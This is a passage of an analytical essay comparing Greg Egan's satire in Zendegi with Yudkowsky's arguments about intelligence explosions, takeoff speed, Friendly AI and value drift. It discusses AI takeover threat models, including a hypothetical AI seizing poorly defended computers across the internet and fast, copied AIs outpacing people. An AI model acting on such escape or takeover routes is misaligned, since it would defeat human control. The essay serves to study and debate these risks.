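The top row is the most favorable to the institute. The first five redesigns together take 23¼ months, and all the rest, however many there are, fit into the last three weeks or so. An outside observer would see two fairly quiet years and then an explosion. So Yudkowsky could be right that the explosion would take weeks even if the whole process took years.

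But halving is a generous assumption. If each redesign instead makes the machine ten per cent more able, and a machine ten per cent more able works ten per cent faster, the total is 132 months, or eleven years. If each improvement is also ten per cent harder to find than the last, the two effects cancel and every redesign takes a full year. The machine's abilities still grow exponentially, as Churchland was promised, but they take more than seven years to double.

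The last row shows what happens if part of every cycle can't be sped up. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), the post with his main argument about speed, pointed out that an AI would have to test its ideas, and gave the Large Hadron Collider as an example. An AI can't make a particle accelerator run faster by thinking faster. If every cycle includes a month of experiments, each cycle takes at least a month, and the total time grows without limit as cycles are added.

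Redesigns can be fast even if their total time has no limit. If each redesign doubled the machine's ability, ten would make it about a thousand times as able, and they would take 34 months on the assumptions in the last row of the table. Yudkowsky also thought that a well-designed mind would need much less data than people assume. The length of the experiments therefore matters a lot, and neither side had measured it.

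Yudkowsky didn't do this sort of calculation because he thought real development would have too many bottlenecks and windfalls for anyone to predict its course with mathematics. He made only a qualitative forecast, "AI go FOOM". In *Hard Takeoff* he compared self-improvement to investing in bonds. Investing a constant amount gives steady growth, *y* = *mt*, while reinvesting the returns gives exponential growth, d*y*/d*t* = *my*. He expected an AI that rewrote its own thinking to go further than that, because it would also be getting better at investing. Such a process should either run out of improvements quickly or go FOOM, and anything in between would require an exactly right law of diminishing returns.

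One of the windfalls he had in mind was hardware. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors whose current plans for improving itself will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and has 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster, those plans take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement also runs on the added hardware.

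Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) compares AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. Whether the reaction sustained itself depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission caused. Yudkowsky had used the same story in his chapter, where he contrasted one improvement leading to 0.9994 others on average with one leading to 1.0006. At 0.9994 the chain dies out after about 1,700 improvements in all, while at 1.0006 it can continue indefinitely. A tiny, gradual change in the design can therefore produce a huge change in the result, so steady progress doesn't rule out a sudden jump. The comparison doesn't show how fast that jump would be, however. Physicists could measure the small fraction of a second a neutron takes to cause the next fission, but nobody in 2008 knew how long one AI improvement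 would take to cause the next.

His readers noticed the problem. One of them, Phil, commented on *Hard Takeoff* that somebody with no quantitative model has no grounds for allowing a FOOM of one day while ruling out one of six months. Yudkowsky answered that a week and a century look very different to us but are only about four powers of ten apart, which is a narrow range for a computer that does two billion steps a second. He saw no reason why an AI should land in that range, and said it would either be bottlenecked or go FOOM.

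This argument is clever, and I. J. Good's explosion might well behave that way if it started from nowhere. But Phil answered that people build the early versions, at a human pace, and that even a very able AI would rely on people for a while to make its parts. Another commenter observed that the growth rate *m* can take any value, and that no special value separates fast from slow. The table gives them some support. Every value of *r* from a half to 0.99 gives a total between two years and a century, and that is a wider range of *r* than the word "keyhole" suggests. Yudkowsky could still say that *r* wouldn't stay constant for long.

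Others objected that the supply of improvements is limited. The LessWrong post *Why AI may not foom* argues that a program that is already 25 per cent efficient can double its efficiency only twice. After that it needs better hardware, which takes time to make.

Egan therefore got the timescale right, but he exaggerated by making Esch sure that the endpoint is simply a matter of logic. Yudkowsky considered sharp jumps in intelligence the most probable outcome, but he said in the chapter that he couldn't calculate it and that a good strategy mustn't fail badly if no jump came. Esch leaves out both reservations. A donor could easily do the same, which may be why Churchland's version contains neither.

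The argument about takeoff speed has continued. Scott Alexander reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had replaced Hanson as the defender of a gradual takeoff, though Christiano gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, still predicts uneven progress, with jumps when AI gains some missing ability, perhaps long-term memory.

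"Recursive self-improvement" has come to mean something broader. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, uses it in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* for everything from AI doing a small part of the work of building the next AI to AI doing most of it.

To see how partial automation would affect the table, suppose that an AI does a quarter of the work on a redesign instantly and nothing else speeds up. A 12-month redesign would then take nine months. If every later redesign shrank in the same proportion, the whole series would take 48 months. But one shorter redesign is no evidence that the next will shrink as much, and the nine months would still include any experiments and training that people have to wait for.

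In 2008 Yudkowsky expected the real FOOM to come once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. An AI that did a quarter of the work would still fall short of that, so slow progress at that stage wouldn't show that he was wrong. A commenter under *Hard Takeoff*, who took the term to mean a takeoff without warning, thought that such a late threshold might give people years or decades of warning.

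### Benign by definition

Esch reassures Bello that each Godlet will, by definition, be superior to the last in benignity as well as intelligence. Egan is attributing to the Project an assumption that Yudkowsky spent most of the decade warning against.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that the obvious path to a global catastrophe is a mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly. Not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly in itself, he wrote, provided you know that you don't know. He imagined researchers who get a program to work by piling up tricks they don't fully understand, and have strong but vague expectations that it will be kind. He compared them to an alchemist who is sure that his reagents will turn lead into gold, and never asks why they shouldn't turn gold into lead. This describes Esch very well, though Yudkowsky wrote it before Egan had started the novel.

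Yudkowsky's reason was that "AI" covers an enormous range of possible minds. People expect a clever machine to be decent, or at least to have recognisable motives, because every intelligent creature they have met was human. He thought that any two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia. An AI's goals would depend on how someone built it.

Yudkowsky illustrated how this could go wrong with a story about the US Army, which he admitted might be apocryphal. Researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It correctly classifies another 100 photographs they had kept back, but when the army tries it, it does no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky worried that an AI could pass every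 test while it was weak, and that its makers would discover what it had really learned only once it was stronger than they were. His own example was a machine trained to value smiling human faces, which might end up covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles.

Years later, Yudkowsky included the claim that AIs are not automatically nice in a list of theses, and asked the economist Bryan Caplan, whose surname Egan may have borrowed, which of them he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed with that claim.

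In one sense, a Friendly AI is benign by definition. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction that pointed readers to the institute's website, defines the term as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity, so a machine that turns hostile was never a Friendly AI. The definition doesn't help anyone find out whether a particular machine qualifies, but Esch treats the label as if a test had shown the machine to be benign.

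Egan may also have garbled a real claim. Yudkowsky held that an AI smart enough to modify itself reliably would preserve its own goals, since a mind that wants something has a reason not to make itself want something else. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes two cases. In the good case, the builders have guaranteed the AI's values strongly enough to survive a billion successive self-modifications. In the default case, researchers with shallow insights build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values drift. Once the AI is clever enough to stop the drift, its values freeze forever as they happen to be at that point.

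Goal preservation can keep a machine as good as it was, but it gives no reason to expect the next one to be better. It would preserve bad goals just as well. Esch takes only the half of the argument that sounds comforting and adds the claim that each machine will be better than the last.

Arithmetic also supports the demand for a guarantee. Suppose each redesign has a 99 per cent chance of leaving the values intact. After a hundred redesigns, the chance that they are still intact is about 37 per cent. For the chance to be the same after a billion redesigns, each one would need a 99.9999999 per cent chance of leaving them intact. Someone who believes in a long chain of machines should therefore worry about benignity far more than someone who doesn't, which is the opposite of Esch's attitude.

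The institute did hope for a very powerful AI, somewhat like Churchland's ruler. In the chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI with molecular machines could presumably solve any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or thinking creatively. He said that curing cancer was too small an example and that ending disease was closer. Churchland lists recognisably the same benefits. But Churchland counts rearranging the matter of the solar system as a benefit too, while Yudkowsky described it chiefly as the way an unfriendly AI would kill us, since we are made of some of that matter.

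Yudkowsky also denied that he wanted a god, though Hanson had said the plan would create "a God to rule over us all." He pointed to his 2004 proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which the AI would work out what human beings would want if they had thought everything through, and act where those wishes agreed. The programmers wouldn't give it their own politics or ideals. He guessed that a good superintelligence would set up better rules for the world, fade into the background, and eventually disappear when nobody needed it.

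Hanson wasn't reassured. He called this a superior kind of love, but still Yudkowsky's love, and said that many people would see an attempt to put them under its control as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that choosing a fair procedure isn't the same as seizing power, just as George Washington wasn't a tyrant for wanting democracy. I think Hanson had the stronger argument on the political question, because the people who would live under the AI had no say in whether someone built it, whereas Congress could overrule Washington.

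Egan's Esch resembles the Singularity Institute in its first year or so. Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of the plan to build Friendly AI, reopened the subject in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). In the discussion below it, he summarised Yudkowsky's original idea as building general AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that it would have good values by default. Another participant posted an AI-compiled history of the institute. It quotes the institute as saying that it began by assuming greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and it dates the change of mind to between 2000 and 2003. The change must have begun early, because *Creating Friendly AI* already treats benevolence as something people have to design.

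The line about benignity is the least fair part of the satire. By the time Egan started *Zendegi*, the institute had been saying the reverse for at least five years. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, criticized its view in October 2010 in "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". A reader could not learn from Esch that the institute considered advanced AI dangerous.

### Building it before someone else does

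Churchland's last argument is that Al Qaeda might build a despotic superintelligence first. Yudkowsky did believe in getting there first, but for another reason.

Yudkowsky thought that good intentions were common and easy to have. "The story isn't about good versus evil," he wrote in the 2008 list. It was about people attempting something nearly impossible and other people who hadn't noticed how hard it was. In the chapter he used the early communists as his example. They were idealists who expected to make people happy, they didn't have the Soviet Union to warn them, and they were neither evil nor unusually stupid. He expected the builders of a catastrophic AI to be like that, and he thought a well-meaning laboratory could cause the disaster he feared without any terrorist group being involved.

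This also removes the contradiction between Esch's guarantee and Churchland's fear of Al Qaeda. Yudkowsky didn't expect machines to be benign automatically, so he cared a great deal about who built the first one.

Yudkowsky did argue that the work was urgent. In the chapter he sorted the possible responses to AI by how many people would have to cooperate. A small group can carry out a local strategy, a majoritarian strategy needs most of the world, and a unanimous one needs everybody. If the first AI to pass some threshold will decide the future, a local strategy is enough in principle, but "someone must get Friendly AI right on the first try", before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. He thought that stopping a technology altogether was usually an impossible unanimous strategy. In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues similarly proposed promoting AI whose benevolent motives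 would stay stable as it improved itself, and they expected a treaty restricting AI research to be hard to enforce.

The institute urged haste at its founding, if Dai's summary is right. Later, Yudkowsky wanted the work on Friendliness to start at once, because it had to be finished before the AI was. He dismissed the idea that people needn't worry until AI existed as "misguided or downright suicidal". But wanting to finish the safety work quickly didn't mean rushing to switch the AI on. A small group that believed a single mistake would be fatal had good reason to take its time over that.

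The chapter also explains a rivalry that looks arbitrary in *Zendegi*, where Churchland deserts the uploaders for the Project. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would almost certainly come before uploading, since anyone able to scan and run a whole brain would already have more computing power, and probably better brain science, than an AI needs. He compared upgrading a scanned human into a superintelligence to inflating a bird to the size of a 747, when it would be easier to build the 747. He also noted that researchers would spend the years before the first upload studying detailed pictures of neural circuits, and presumably learning from them.

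That makes Esch's "vital clues" from the Human Connectome Project less silly than they look. If Yudkowsky was right, brain scans good enough for Nasim's work would help the AI builders before they helped Caplan. Egan's joke is about the five years and the Godlet, but the institute would have predicted that AI builders would borrow from brain research.

Yudkowsky was less dogmatic about the order than the aeroplane suggests. He said he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced humans turned up and built a Friendly AI first, and that he might switch jobs if someone found an easier and safer route.

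Dai's objections to the plan are more damaging than Egan's, because they grant most of its premises. Dai argues that a small team working fast and in secret can't trust its own checking. He points to cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs that others found, years later, to rest on false assumptions. This happened even though the subject is much simpler and the whole field was free to look for errors. He considers it lucky that the institute's ideas fell well short of working. If they had almost worked, he thinks, the institute itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

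A commenter who worked through the same question disagreed. He argued that the attempt needn't be reckless, because a project that solved the problem should go ahead and one that didn't should build nothing. This depends on the team being able to tell whether it has solved the problem, and Esch would have had no doubt that his had.

By 2013 Yudkowsky was less attached to the idea that the institute had to build the AI itself. He said in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that it didn't necessarily have to be built "in MIRI's basement", but that whoever built it would need a level of concern far beyond anything he saw in existing projects.

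The institute has since reversed its position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for nobody to build superintelligence and want governments to agree on a halt. This is the unanimous strategy that Yudkowsky had called impossible. Malo Bourgon, who now runs the institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to have a superintelligence at some point. The old hope remains, but the institute no longer thinks that anyone is close to knowing how to make one safe.

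Others have continued to reason as Churchland does, though the institute's version of the argument has not lasted. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI systems which help to make smarter AI systems could give the United States a lasting advantage over China. The rival in this argument is China rather than Al Qaeda, and the people making it have the means to act on it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such efforts, argues that an intelligence explosion becomes far more probable if companies choose to automate AI research.

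Egan was therefore half right here. The institute did want the first superintelligence to be one it approved of, and some of its critics still find that the most alarming thing about it. But the institute feared careless colleagues, and Egan added the foreign enemy through his character Churchland.

### Five billion dollars

In the novel, the Project spends five billion dollars over fifteen years, while the real institute was a small charity that ran on well under a million dollars a year around 2010. At a million a year, Churchland's fortune would have funded the institute for five thousand years. The half a million dollars that Caplan offers Nasim on her doorstep would have been a large gift to the institute.

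Yudkowsky didn't expect sums like Churchland's either. His example of a large budget for a local strategy was a hundred million dollars, which he said isn't easy to obtain, whereas the Project spends that much in four months.

The five billion is wrong as a description of the institute's finances, and Egan can hardly have meant it as one. It works better as a thought experiment about what would happen if the institute's pitch reached somebody with unlimited money and a fear of death. In the novel, the money goes on salaries and talk, and some of Yudkowsky's own readers were already complaining about the talk. Under *What I Think, If Not Why*, a commenter calling himself AGI Researcher agreed that Friendly AI was critically important but complained of no visible progress since 2004. Another was exasperated that the main document on the AI's goals dated from that year and was, by its own account,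 already obsolete when written. Someone asked what would count as visible progress, and suggested the quarter of a million page views that Overcoming Bias was getting every month.

The complaint was reasonable, because a donor can't easily tell an organisation that is carefully working out a theory from one that is only talking. But Yudkowsky believed that nobody should start building until the theory was right, so by his own standards the lack of a machine was no evidence of failure. Esch says after fifteen years that the theory is finished, which the institute did not claim. In 2013 the institute gave up its other activities to concentrate on mathematical research, and it has since concluded that the problem was much harder than it had hoped.

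The large fortunes went to organisations other than the institute. According to an article that Dai summarised, Shane Legg first encountered the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. In 2010, the year *Zendegi* came out, Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind, which Google later bought, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. A participant in the 2025 discussion doubted that the institute's own plan to build an AI had done much to speed up the AI race, but thought there was a stronger case that Yudkowsky's talks and introductions had.

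## Egan's stated objections to transhumanism and superintelligence

Egan was already arguing with transhumanists in public by April 2008, when he was at most a few months into writing *Zendegi*. That month he joined a discussion on the blog of Russell Blackford, the Australian philosopher who interviewed him later that year. Blackford had asked, in a post called "Transhumanism still at the crossroads", whether the word "transhumanism" carried too much baggage to be useful. Readers left 185 comments, many as long as posts.

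Blackford (2009), in *On the baggage of transhumanism*, recalled the debate and defended a modest version of transhumanism, the view that technology will one day change people enough for the result to count as posthuman. This view doesn't require belief in a Singularity, and Blackford was sceptical of one. He thought he probably counted as a transhumanist, though a very conservative one.

Blackford noted that Egan agreed with much of this. But Egan told Blackford's readers that he treated the transhumanist label as "a useful filter to identify crackpots", and that anyone who didn't want to sink with the "drooling sub-Nietzschean mob" should find a better name or do without one.

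Egan allowed that a handful of transhumanists thought rationally about the future, but he compared the rest to a "religious cargo cult" that expected "magical powers" from any AI able to modify itself. Cargo cults were movements in the Pacific whose followers built imitation airstrips in the hope that planes full of goods would land on them. Within days, Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism who taught at Berkeley, copied much of what Egan wrote into *Postmarxist Aesthetics and Politics* (2008), a page on his blog Amor Mundi. The Bootstrap Project in *Zendegi* is the same kind of cult with paid staff, and Egan had described such a cult two years before the project appeared in print.

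Egan also thought "transhumanism" sounded like "a suicide note for the species", because it implied that everything about present-day people should be discarded. He shared Blackford's concern that many prominent transhumanists were anti-egalitarian. He was especially critical of people who want to turn Jupiter into computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, so that they can play 10^20 characters at once in a role-playing game. He found them far more odious than somebody who thinks the whole subject is gibberish and just wants healthy children.

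Egan admitted that he had read little about transhumanism and that his impression came mostly from the popular media and blogs he had stumbled on. He acknowledged that anyone who sampled quantum mechanics that way would think it was full of crackpots too. But he said quantum mechanics had solid academic work behind it, whereas transhumanism owed as much to science fiction and its fans as to philosophy. He also said that most of the transhumanists he met online could not separate what was imminent from what might be possible one day, or from what they wished for.

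A filter like this saves reading time, but it can't show that a particular claim is false, and it would have excluded Blackford. Carrico agreed with most of the comments but pointed out that Egan was reporting impressions, not attempting a full critique. He also thought Egan was too kind in blaming muddled fans. Carrico thought the promises of superintelligence, very long life and abundance drew on the old idea of an all-knowing, all-powerful and all-loving God. Egan makes much the same point through Churchland, who is promised exactly that.

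### "SF-grade" ideas

In the *Aurealis* interview, Blackford suggested that Egan was uncomfortable being an icon to transhumanists. Egan said he didn't mind that they enjoyed his books and didn't feel they had misread his work. He said he would have disagreed with them just as strongly if he had never written a novel.

Egan said the disagreement was mainly about the difference between science and "SF-grade" ideas. All science fiction writers gloss over some of the difficulties in making their invented technology work, because they are telling a story rather than making a sober forecast. For that purpose, an idea is good enough if it doesn't obviously violate the laws of physics or logic. Egan thought that a great many transhumanists took any desirable idea that met this standard and assumed it would be possible, practical, "and maybe even just around the corner".

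Consistency with known laws of nature is a very low standard. Suppose a scenario depends on five inventions that break no known law, each with an 80 per cent chance of working out. If the chances are independent, all five will work out only about a third of the time. For the scenario to be 90 per cent likely, each invention would need a chance of about 98 per cent. A believer can answer that several routes may lead to the same result, which raises the odds, but he still has to estimate the odds of each route.

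Egan told Farr in 1997 that popular science goes off in fashionable directions and drags science fiction writers along with it, and that it had sometimes led him astray. By then he was reading postgraduate physics textbooks rather than popular science.

Egan illustrated the transhumanist attitude with an email he had received. The writer said it was criminal that not every intelligent person in the world was working on uploading, since immortal software would have no significant human problems left, and that those who hadn't helped would have the blood of everyone who died in the meantime on their hands. Egan called this stupendously naive. He said he was as much in favour of universal immortality as anyone, but that if cheap uploading arrived in ten years, the upheaval could easily make a century of ordinary bloodshed "look like a walk in the park".

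The emailer had a point. More than 50 million people die every year, so if uploading works and extra effort would bring it a year closer, that effort is worth a great deal. But the argument depends on both conditions, and Egan thought the scanning alone might take half a century longer than the computers. His own prediction of bloodshed isn't well supported either, since he gave no reasons for it in the interview. There are a few in the novel, where even a virtual footballer with no inner life provokes both the clerics and the Cis-Humanist League.

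The emailer is also a plausible partial model for Nate Caplan. He was a stranger obsessed with uploading who contacted Egan uninvited, much as Caplan turns up at Nasim's door. But he moralized more than Caplan, who never pretends to want uploading for anyone but himself.

Egan then said he was utterly amazed by the idea that we should hand the planet over to a benign superintelligent AI as quickly as possible. His brief summary of the case for it closely matches the speeches of Churchland and Esch.

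| | Egan in the interview | *Zendegi* |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A seed AI rewrites itself, and gets better at rewriting itself | An AI designs a better successor, which does the same |
| Result | An AI that is effectively omnipotent | A being with godlike powers |
| Its role | To take charge of the planet, benignly | To rule the planet and end war, disease and death |
| Reason to hurry | A non-benign AI might enslave us first | Al Qaeda might build a despotic AI first |
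| Speed | No figure | Weeks, or perhaps hours |
| Why people believe it | They mistake an SF-grade idea for a likely one | Churchland has got used to dismissing "mere technical problems" |

Egan granted that none of this obviously broke the laws of physics or logic, and that it had made for very enjoyable fiction by writers like Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the word "Singularity". But he said that people who had convinced themselves it was overwhelmingly likely in the real world "are waving their hands at close to the speed of light". "Keep using crappy software, or the AI overlord will eat your children," he joked when Blackford offered him the last word.

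These are good jokes, but Egan didn't say which step of the argument fails. Judging by the arithmetic of self-improvement, the weak step seems to be the assumption about how long each redesign takes, which he never mentioned. His objection does work against the believers' confidence, which was his target. But someone who thinks a hard takeoff is just likely enough to be worth preparing for can accept his whole answer and still prepare.

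The interview also makes Egan's portrayal of Esch as careless harder to excuse. Egan described people who wanted a benign superintelligence because they feared a hostile one, so he knew in 2008 that believers did not expect every clever machine to be kind. If he wrote the book in order, he created Esch after the interview, and ignorance of the danger can't explain why he had Esch guarantee each Godlet's benignity "by definition". Perhaps Egan had other enthusiasts in mind, or found the guarantee funnier.

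### What Egan accepts

Egan accepts that software can think. In a 1998 interview with Carlos Pavón for the Spanish magazine *Gigamesh*, he disagreed with the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that computers could never be conscious. Egan thought Penrose had been misled by comparing the most primitive computers with the most sophisticated brains. He thought computers would be as conscious as any human being once they had the same built-in tools, flexibility and breadth of education, though this might take a century or more. In his own lifetime, he expected to see simpler conscious software, perhaps a simulated lizard in a virtual environment.

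He was just as relaxed about long life. He told David Conyers in 2009 that he doubted anyone would ever be literally immortal, but he saw nothing alienating in a tougher body or backup copies of a mind. In answer to critics who would miss human frailty, he described a person who moves from a country where women die in childbirth and infections go untreated to a country without those problems. If you asked that person about their lost frailty, he said, "they'd just laugh". In the *Aurealis* interview he told readers who felt that backups spoiled the drama of his novels to get over it.

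Egan worries about how people will treat conscious software. He told Marisa O'Keeffe in 1998 that it would be a horrible irony if laboratories replaced their animals with simulations and the simulations suffered as much as any lab rat.

He took up that worry in "Crystal Nights", a story he published in the British magazine *Interzone* in spring 2008, around the time he was arguing on Blackford's blog. Daniel Cliff, a very rich man with an extraordinarily fast processor, decides to evolve artificial minds in a simulated world. He tries to hire a researcher, who refuses because the method means breeding and killing conscious creatures. Cliff goes ahead anyway, plays god to the creatures that survive and expects them to be useful to him, but they find a way to escape his control.

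Cliff, in "Crystal Nights", is as rich and impatient as Churchland in *Zendegi*, but his project works, so Egan could imagine people creating minds that surpass their own. In both stories Egan mocks a rich man's belief that what he pays for will look after him.

Egan also told Conyers that he hated the word "transhuman", because it suggested beings who had become "something alien and incomprehensible to us". He preferred to stress how much people of every era have in common. Some critics think this shows in his characters. *Roundtable on Greg Egan* (Burnham and Raven, 2012) discusses the complaint that his posthumans are ordinary people in virtual reality. Raven replied that readers would call them unrelatable if they were any stranger.

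Egan gave Blackford a similar reason. Characters in his novel *Incandescence* can take whole skills from a library, but from moment to moment they think as we do. He said that future minds might be hard for us to relate to, but that there wasn't much point in writing a novel about them. His fiction is therefore poor evidence of what he believes about superhuman minds.

### Cognitive universality

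Egan gave his actual view in the *Aurealis* interview, when Blackford asked about Freud's claim that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud himself had each knocked humanity off a pedestal. Egan thought there was a limit to how far this could go. His answer amounts to cognitive universality, the view that any mind capable of abstract reasoning can, given time and notes, understand what any other mind can. It runs as follows:

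1. A computer is Turing-complete if it can perform a certain set of quite basic operations. The name comes from the mathematician Alan Turing.
2. Any Turing-complete computer can be programmed to do any calculation that any other computer can do, though perhaps more slowly.
3. So Egan's 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. The one exception is responding to outside events in real time.
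4. Something broadly similar is probably true of minds. Others may think faster or have more facts to hand, but they use the same basic set of general-purpose tools.
5. Human beings can reason abstractly, so we already have those tools.

Egan concludes that aliens from a billion-year-old civilisation could tell us plenty we didn't know, but that with enough patience and "a very large notebook" we could understand all of it.

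The first three steps are ordinary computer science. One machine can run a program that describes another machine and work out, operation by operation, what the other would do, but this takes extra time and storage. A gigabyte of memory, about what a cheap iMac had in 2008, would fill some 1,200 Amiga floppies. If the Amiga is a thousand times slower, it needs about six weeks to do an hour of the iMac's work, not counting the time spent swapping disks.

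Egan's argument depends on its fourth step, which he introduces with "I suspect". The LessWrong post *greg egan and the incomprehensible* contrasts his view with the one Yudkowsky had taken in "Complex Novelty" (2008). One commenter summarised Yudkowsky's position as the belief that other minds could understand things humans never could, however long they took. Another, who had just finished *Diaspora*, wrote that all the Egan he had read assumed that intelligence can go down from where we are, or sideways in endless directions, but that there is "no meaningful 'up'".

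### Chimps, ants and notebooks

The fourth step is flawed because carrying out a calculation isn't the same as understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. A reader in the thread applied this to Egan's notebook, writing that somebody with enough time, paper and pencils can execute any program, but that he wouldn't claim to understand everything the program was doing.

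Turing completeness is also surprisingly common. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, is Turing-complete, but nobody thinks it understands anything. Another reader had little doubt that someone could train a chimpanzee to simulate a human brain, given infinite time and paper, but there would still be a huge gap between the chimp and the human.

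The notebook argument might also apply to an ant. With unlimited patience and a large enough surface to mark with scent trails, an ant could in principle carry out any computation, and so, by that argument, could come to understand whatever people had to say. Egan would presumably answer that the ant hasn't mastered abstract reasoning. That is a sensible answer, but it means that his argument depends on abstract reasoning, and that Turing completeness provides only an analogy. Nobody has proved that there is only one level of abstract reasoning.

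Memory and lifespan also limit what a person can understand. By one common rough estimate, a brain does a thousand trillion elementary operations a second. A person working through them at one a second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of somebody else's thinking. One reader found it "awfully disingenuous" to say that he could understand something in principle if doing so would take many times the lifetime of the universe.

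Egan probably didn't mean anything like this. He spoke of what the aliens would have to *say*, so he was imagining pupils with good teachers, and pupils do far better than simulators. Schoolchildren now learn calculus in a year or two, though some of the cleverest people in Europe took decades to work it out. The pupil would then use the notebook to keep track of the argument.

A defender of Egan in the same thread argued that anyone who can reliably get from one equation to the next can follow a proof of any length, even if they can hold only a few lines in their head. Paper serves as extra memory and even extra attention, since a person who has lost track can go back. But the defender conceded that using paper this way takes a minimum of skill, which some people may not have. Egan's threshold might therefore lie within the range of human ability, and a person just below it would be in the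 position that Egan says we can never be in.

Even someone above the threshold may check every line of a proof and still not see why it works. In 1976 two mathematicians proved that four colours are enough to colour any map, using a computer to check cases too numerous for people. Mathematicians accept the result but disagree about whether a proof like that explains anything.

Others thought Egan's threshold was too convenient. One reader asked why, if there is only one level of general intelligence, it should be exactly the level at which apes start to farm. He thought there were probably several levels.

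The coincidence is less strange than it looks, because farming and writing may need abstract reasoning. If so, the first species to cross that threshold would start building a civilisation soon afterwards, and would wonder why it had crossed the threshold so recently. But we would then probably be about the slowest and most forgetful creatures that could have done it, leaving a lot of room for faster ones with better memories.

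### Speed, copies and a rapid takeoff

In the interview, Egan discussed universality and the seed AI five questions apart, and didn't use universality as an argument against the seed AI. Readers connected the two in opposite ways. One, in the thread below *greg egan and the incomprehensible*, supposed that Egan would expect faster AIs to squash us in practice. Another thought he dismissed the danger even allowing for their speed.

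Egan's critics seized on his exception for real time. People bidding for the same contract or fighting the same war can't take as long as they like to think. A machine that reasoned like a clever person but a thousand times as fast could give an offer a month's thought and still reply within the hour. Egan had written about this kind of gap himself in *Permutation City*, but there the software people live more slowly than everyone outside, by a factor of seventeen at best.

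The LessWrong post *Greg Egan and the SIAI?* challenged Egan to try his argument on the Aztecs or the inhabitants of Hispaniola, who were as capable of abstract reasoning as the Spaniards. The people of Mexico could have learned to make steel and cannon, and later did, but the Aztec capital fell in 1521, two years after Cortés landed. The example shows that equal intelligence gives little protection against an opponent with a long head start, though it isn't a clean example, because smallpox and Cortés's local allies did much of the damage.

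Software also has an advantage over fast biological thinkers, because it can be copied. A physicist takes about 25 years to raise and educate, and the next one takes just as long. Once one program can do physics, a thousand copies can do it as soon as there are computers to run them. If each thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, together they do a million years of human thinking every year. Copies with the same training and aims might also cooperate better than a human team. They could do all this without any ideas that people couldn't eventually understand.

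If Egan's argument is sound, it refutes the claim, common among enthusiasts, that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to dogs, because nobody can teach a dog algebra but a patient machine could teach us whatever it knew. People could then, in principle, check its reasoning before trusting it. We can't infer from universality what goals such a machine would have, or whether it would explain itself.

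Following an explanation is also easier than discovering what it explains. Most people can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two but take much longer to solve one. Most computer scientists suspect that for large problems of this kind, solving becomes enormously harder than checking, though nobody has proved it. Egan's notebook would help us check solutions, but a machine that is better at solving would still reach them first, and that would be enough for a takeoff.

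Universality even removes one obstacle to a takeoff, the possibility that no mind can understand itself well enough to improve its own design. If every abstract reasoner can understand anything, given time and notes, then an AI with human-level reasoning can understand its own code at least as well as the engineers who wrote it. Egan accepts that such an AI is possible. To rule out a hard takeoff, he would have to argue that improvements come slowly or run out, and he didn't do so in these interviews.

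Egan seems to have come closer in 2008. According to a LessWrong reader who went through Blackford's thread, Egan explained the intuition behind his scorn only in the last few comments. The reader took him to be assuming that people would always have whatever non-conscious software they needed to keep up with any AI. This is a better answer on speed than the notebook, since an accountant with a spreadsheet loses nothing by being slow at sums. But it works only while the tools do nearly all the work. If a job takes ten hours and software can do nine of them, even perfect tools leave a person with an hour of thinking. An AI that did that thinking a thousand times as fast would finish it in less than four seconds.

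## How reviewers, LessWrong readers and Robin Hanson responded

*Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, the post that introduced LessWrong to the satire in *Zendegi*, consists mostly of a long extract from a review. The reviewer thinks the satire is weak, and says Egan has always had trouble portraying people whose views he rejects, who end up as puppets or strawmen, "pure mouthpieces for a viewpoint". In the reviewer's opinion, Egan is too nice to be a nasty satirist and not accurate enough to be a good mimic, so the satire is "a bit feeble" and unlikely to hurt its targets much.

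The complaint about accuracy is partly right, since Esch's guarantee of benignity is nearly the opposite of what the Singularity Institute taught. But Churchland's timetable closely matches Yudkowsky's, so Egan could catch the tone when he wanted to. The complaint about niceness is harder to accept. Nasim's guess about what Caplan thinks of orphans is nasty, and "padded salaries" is an accusation.

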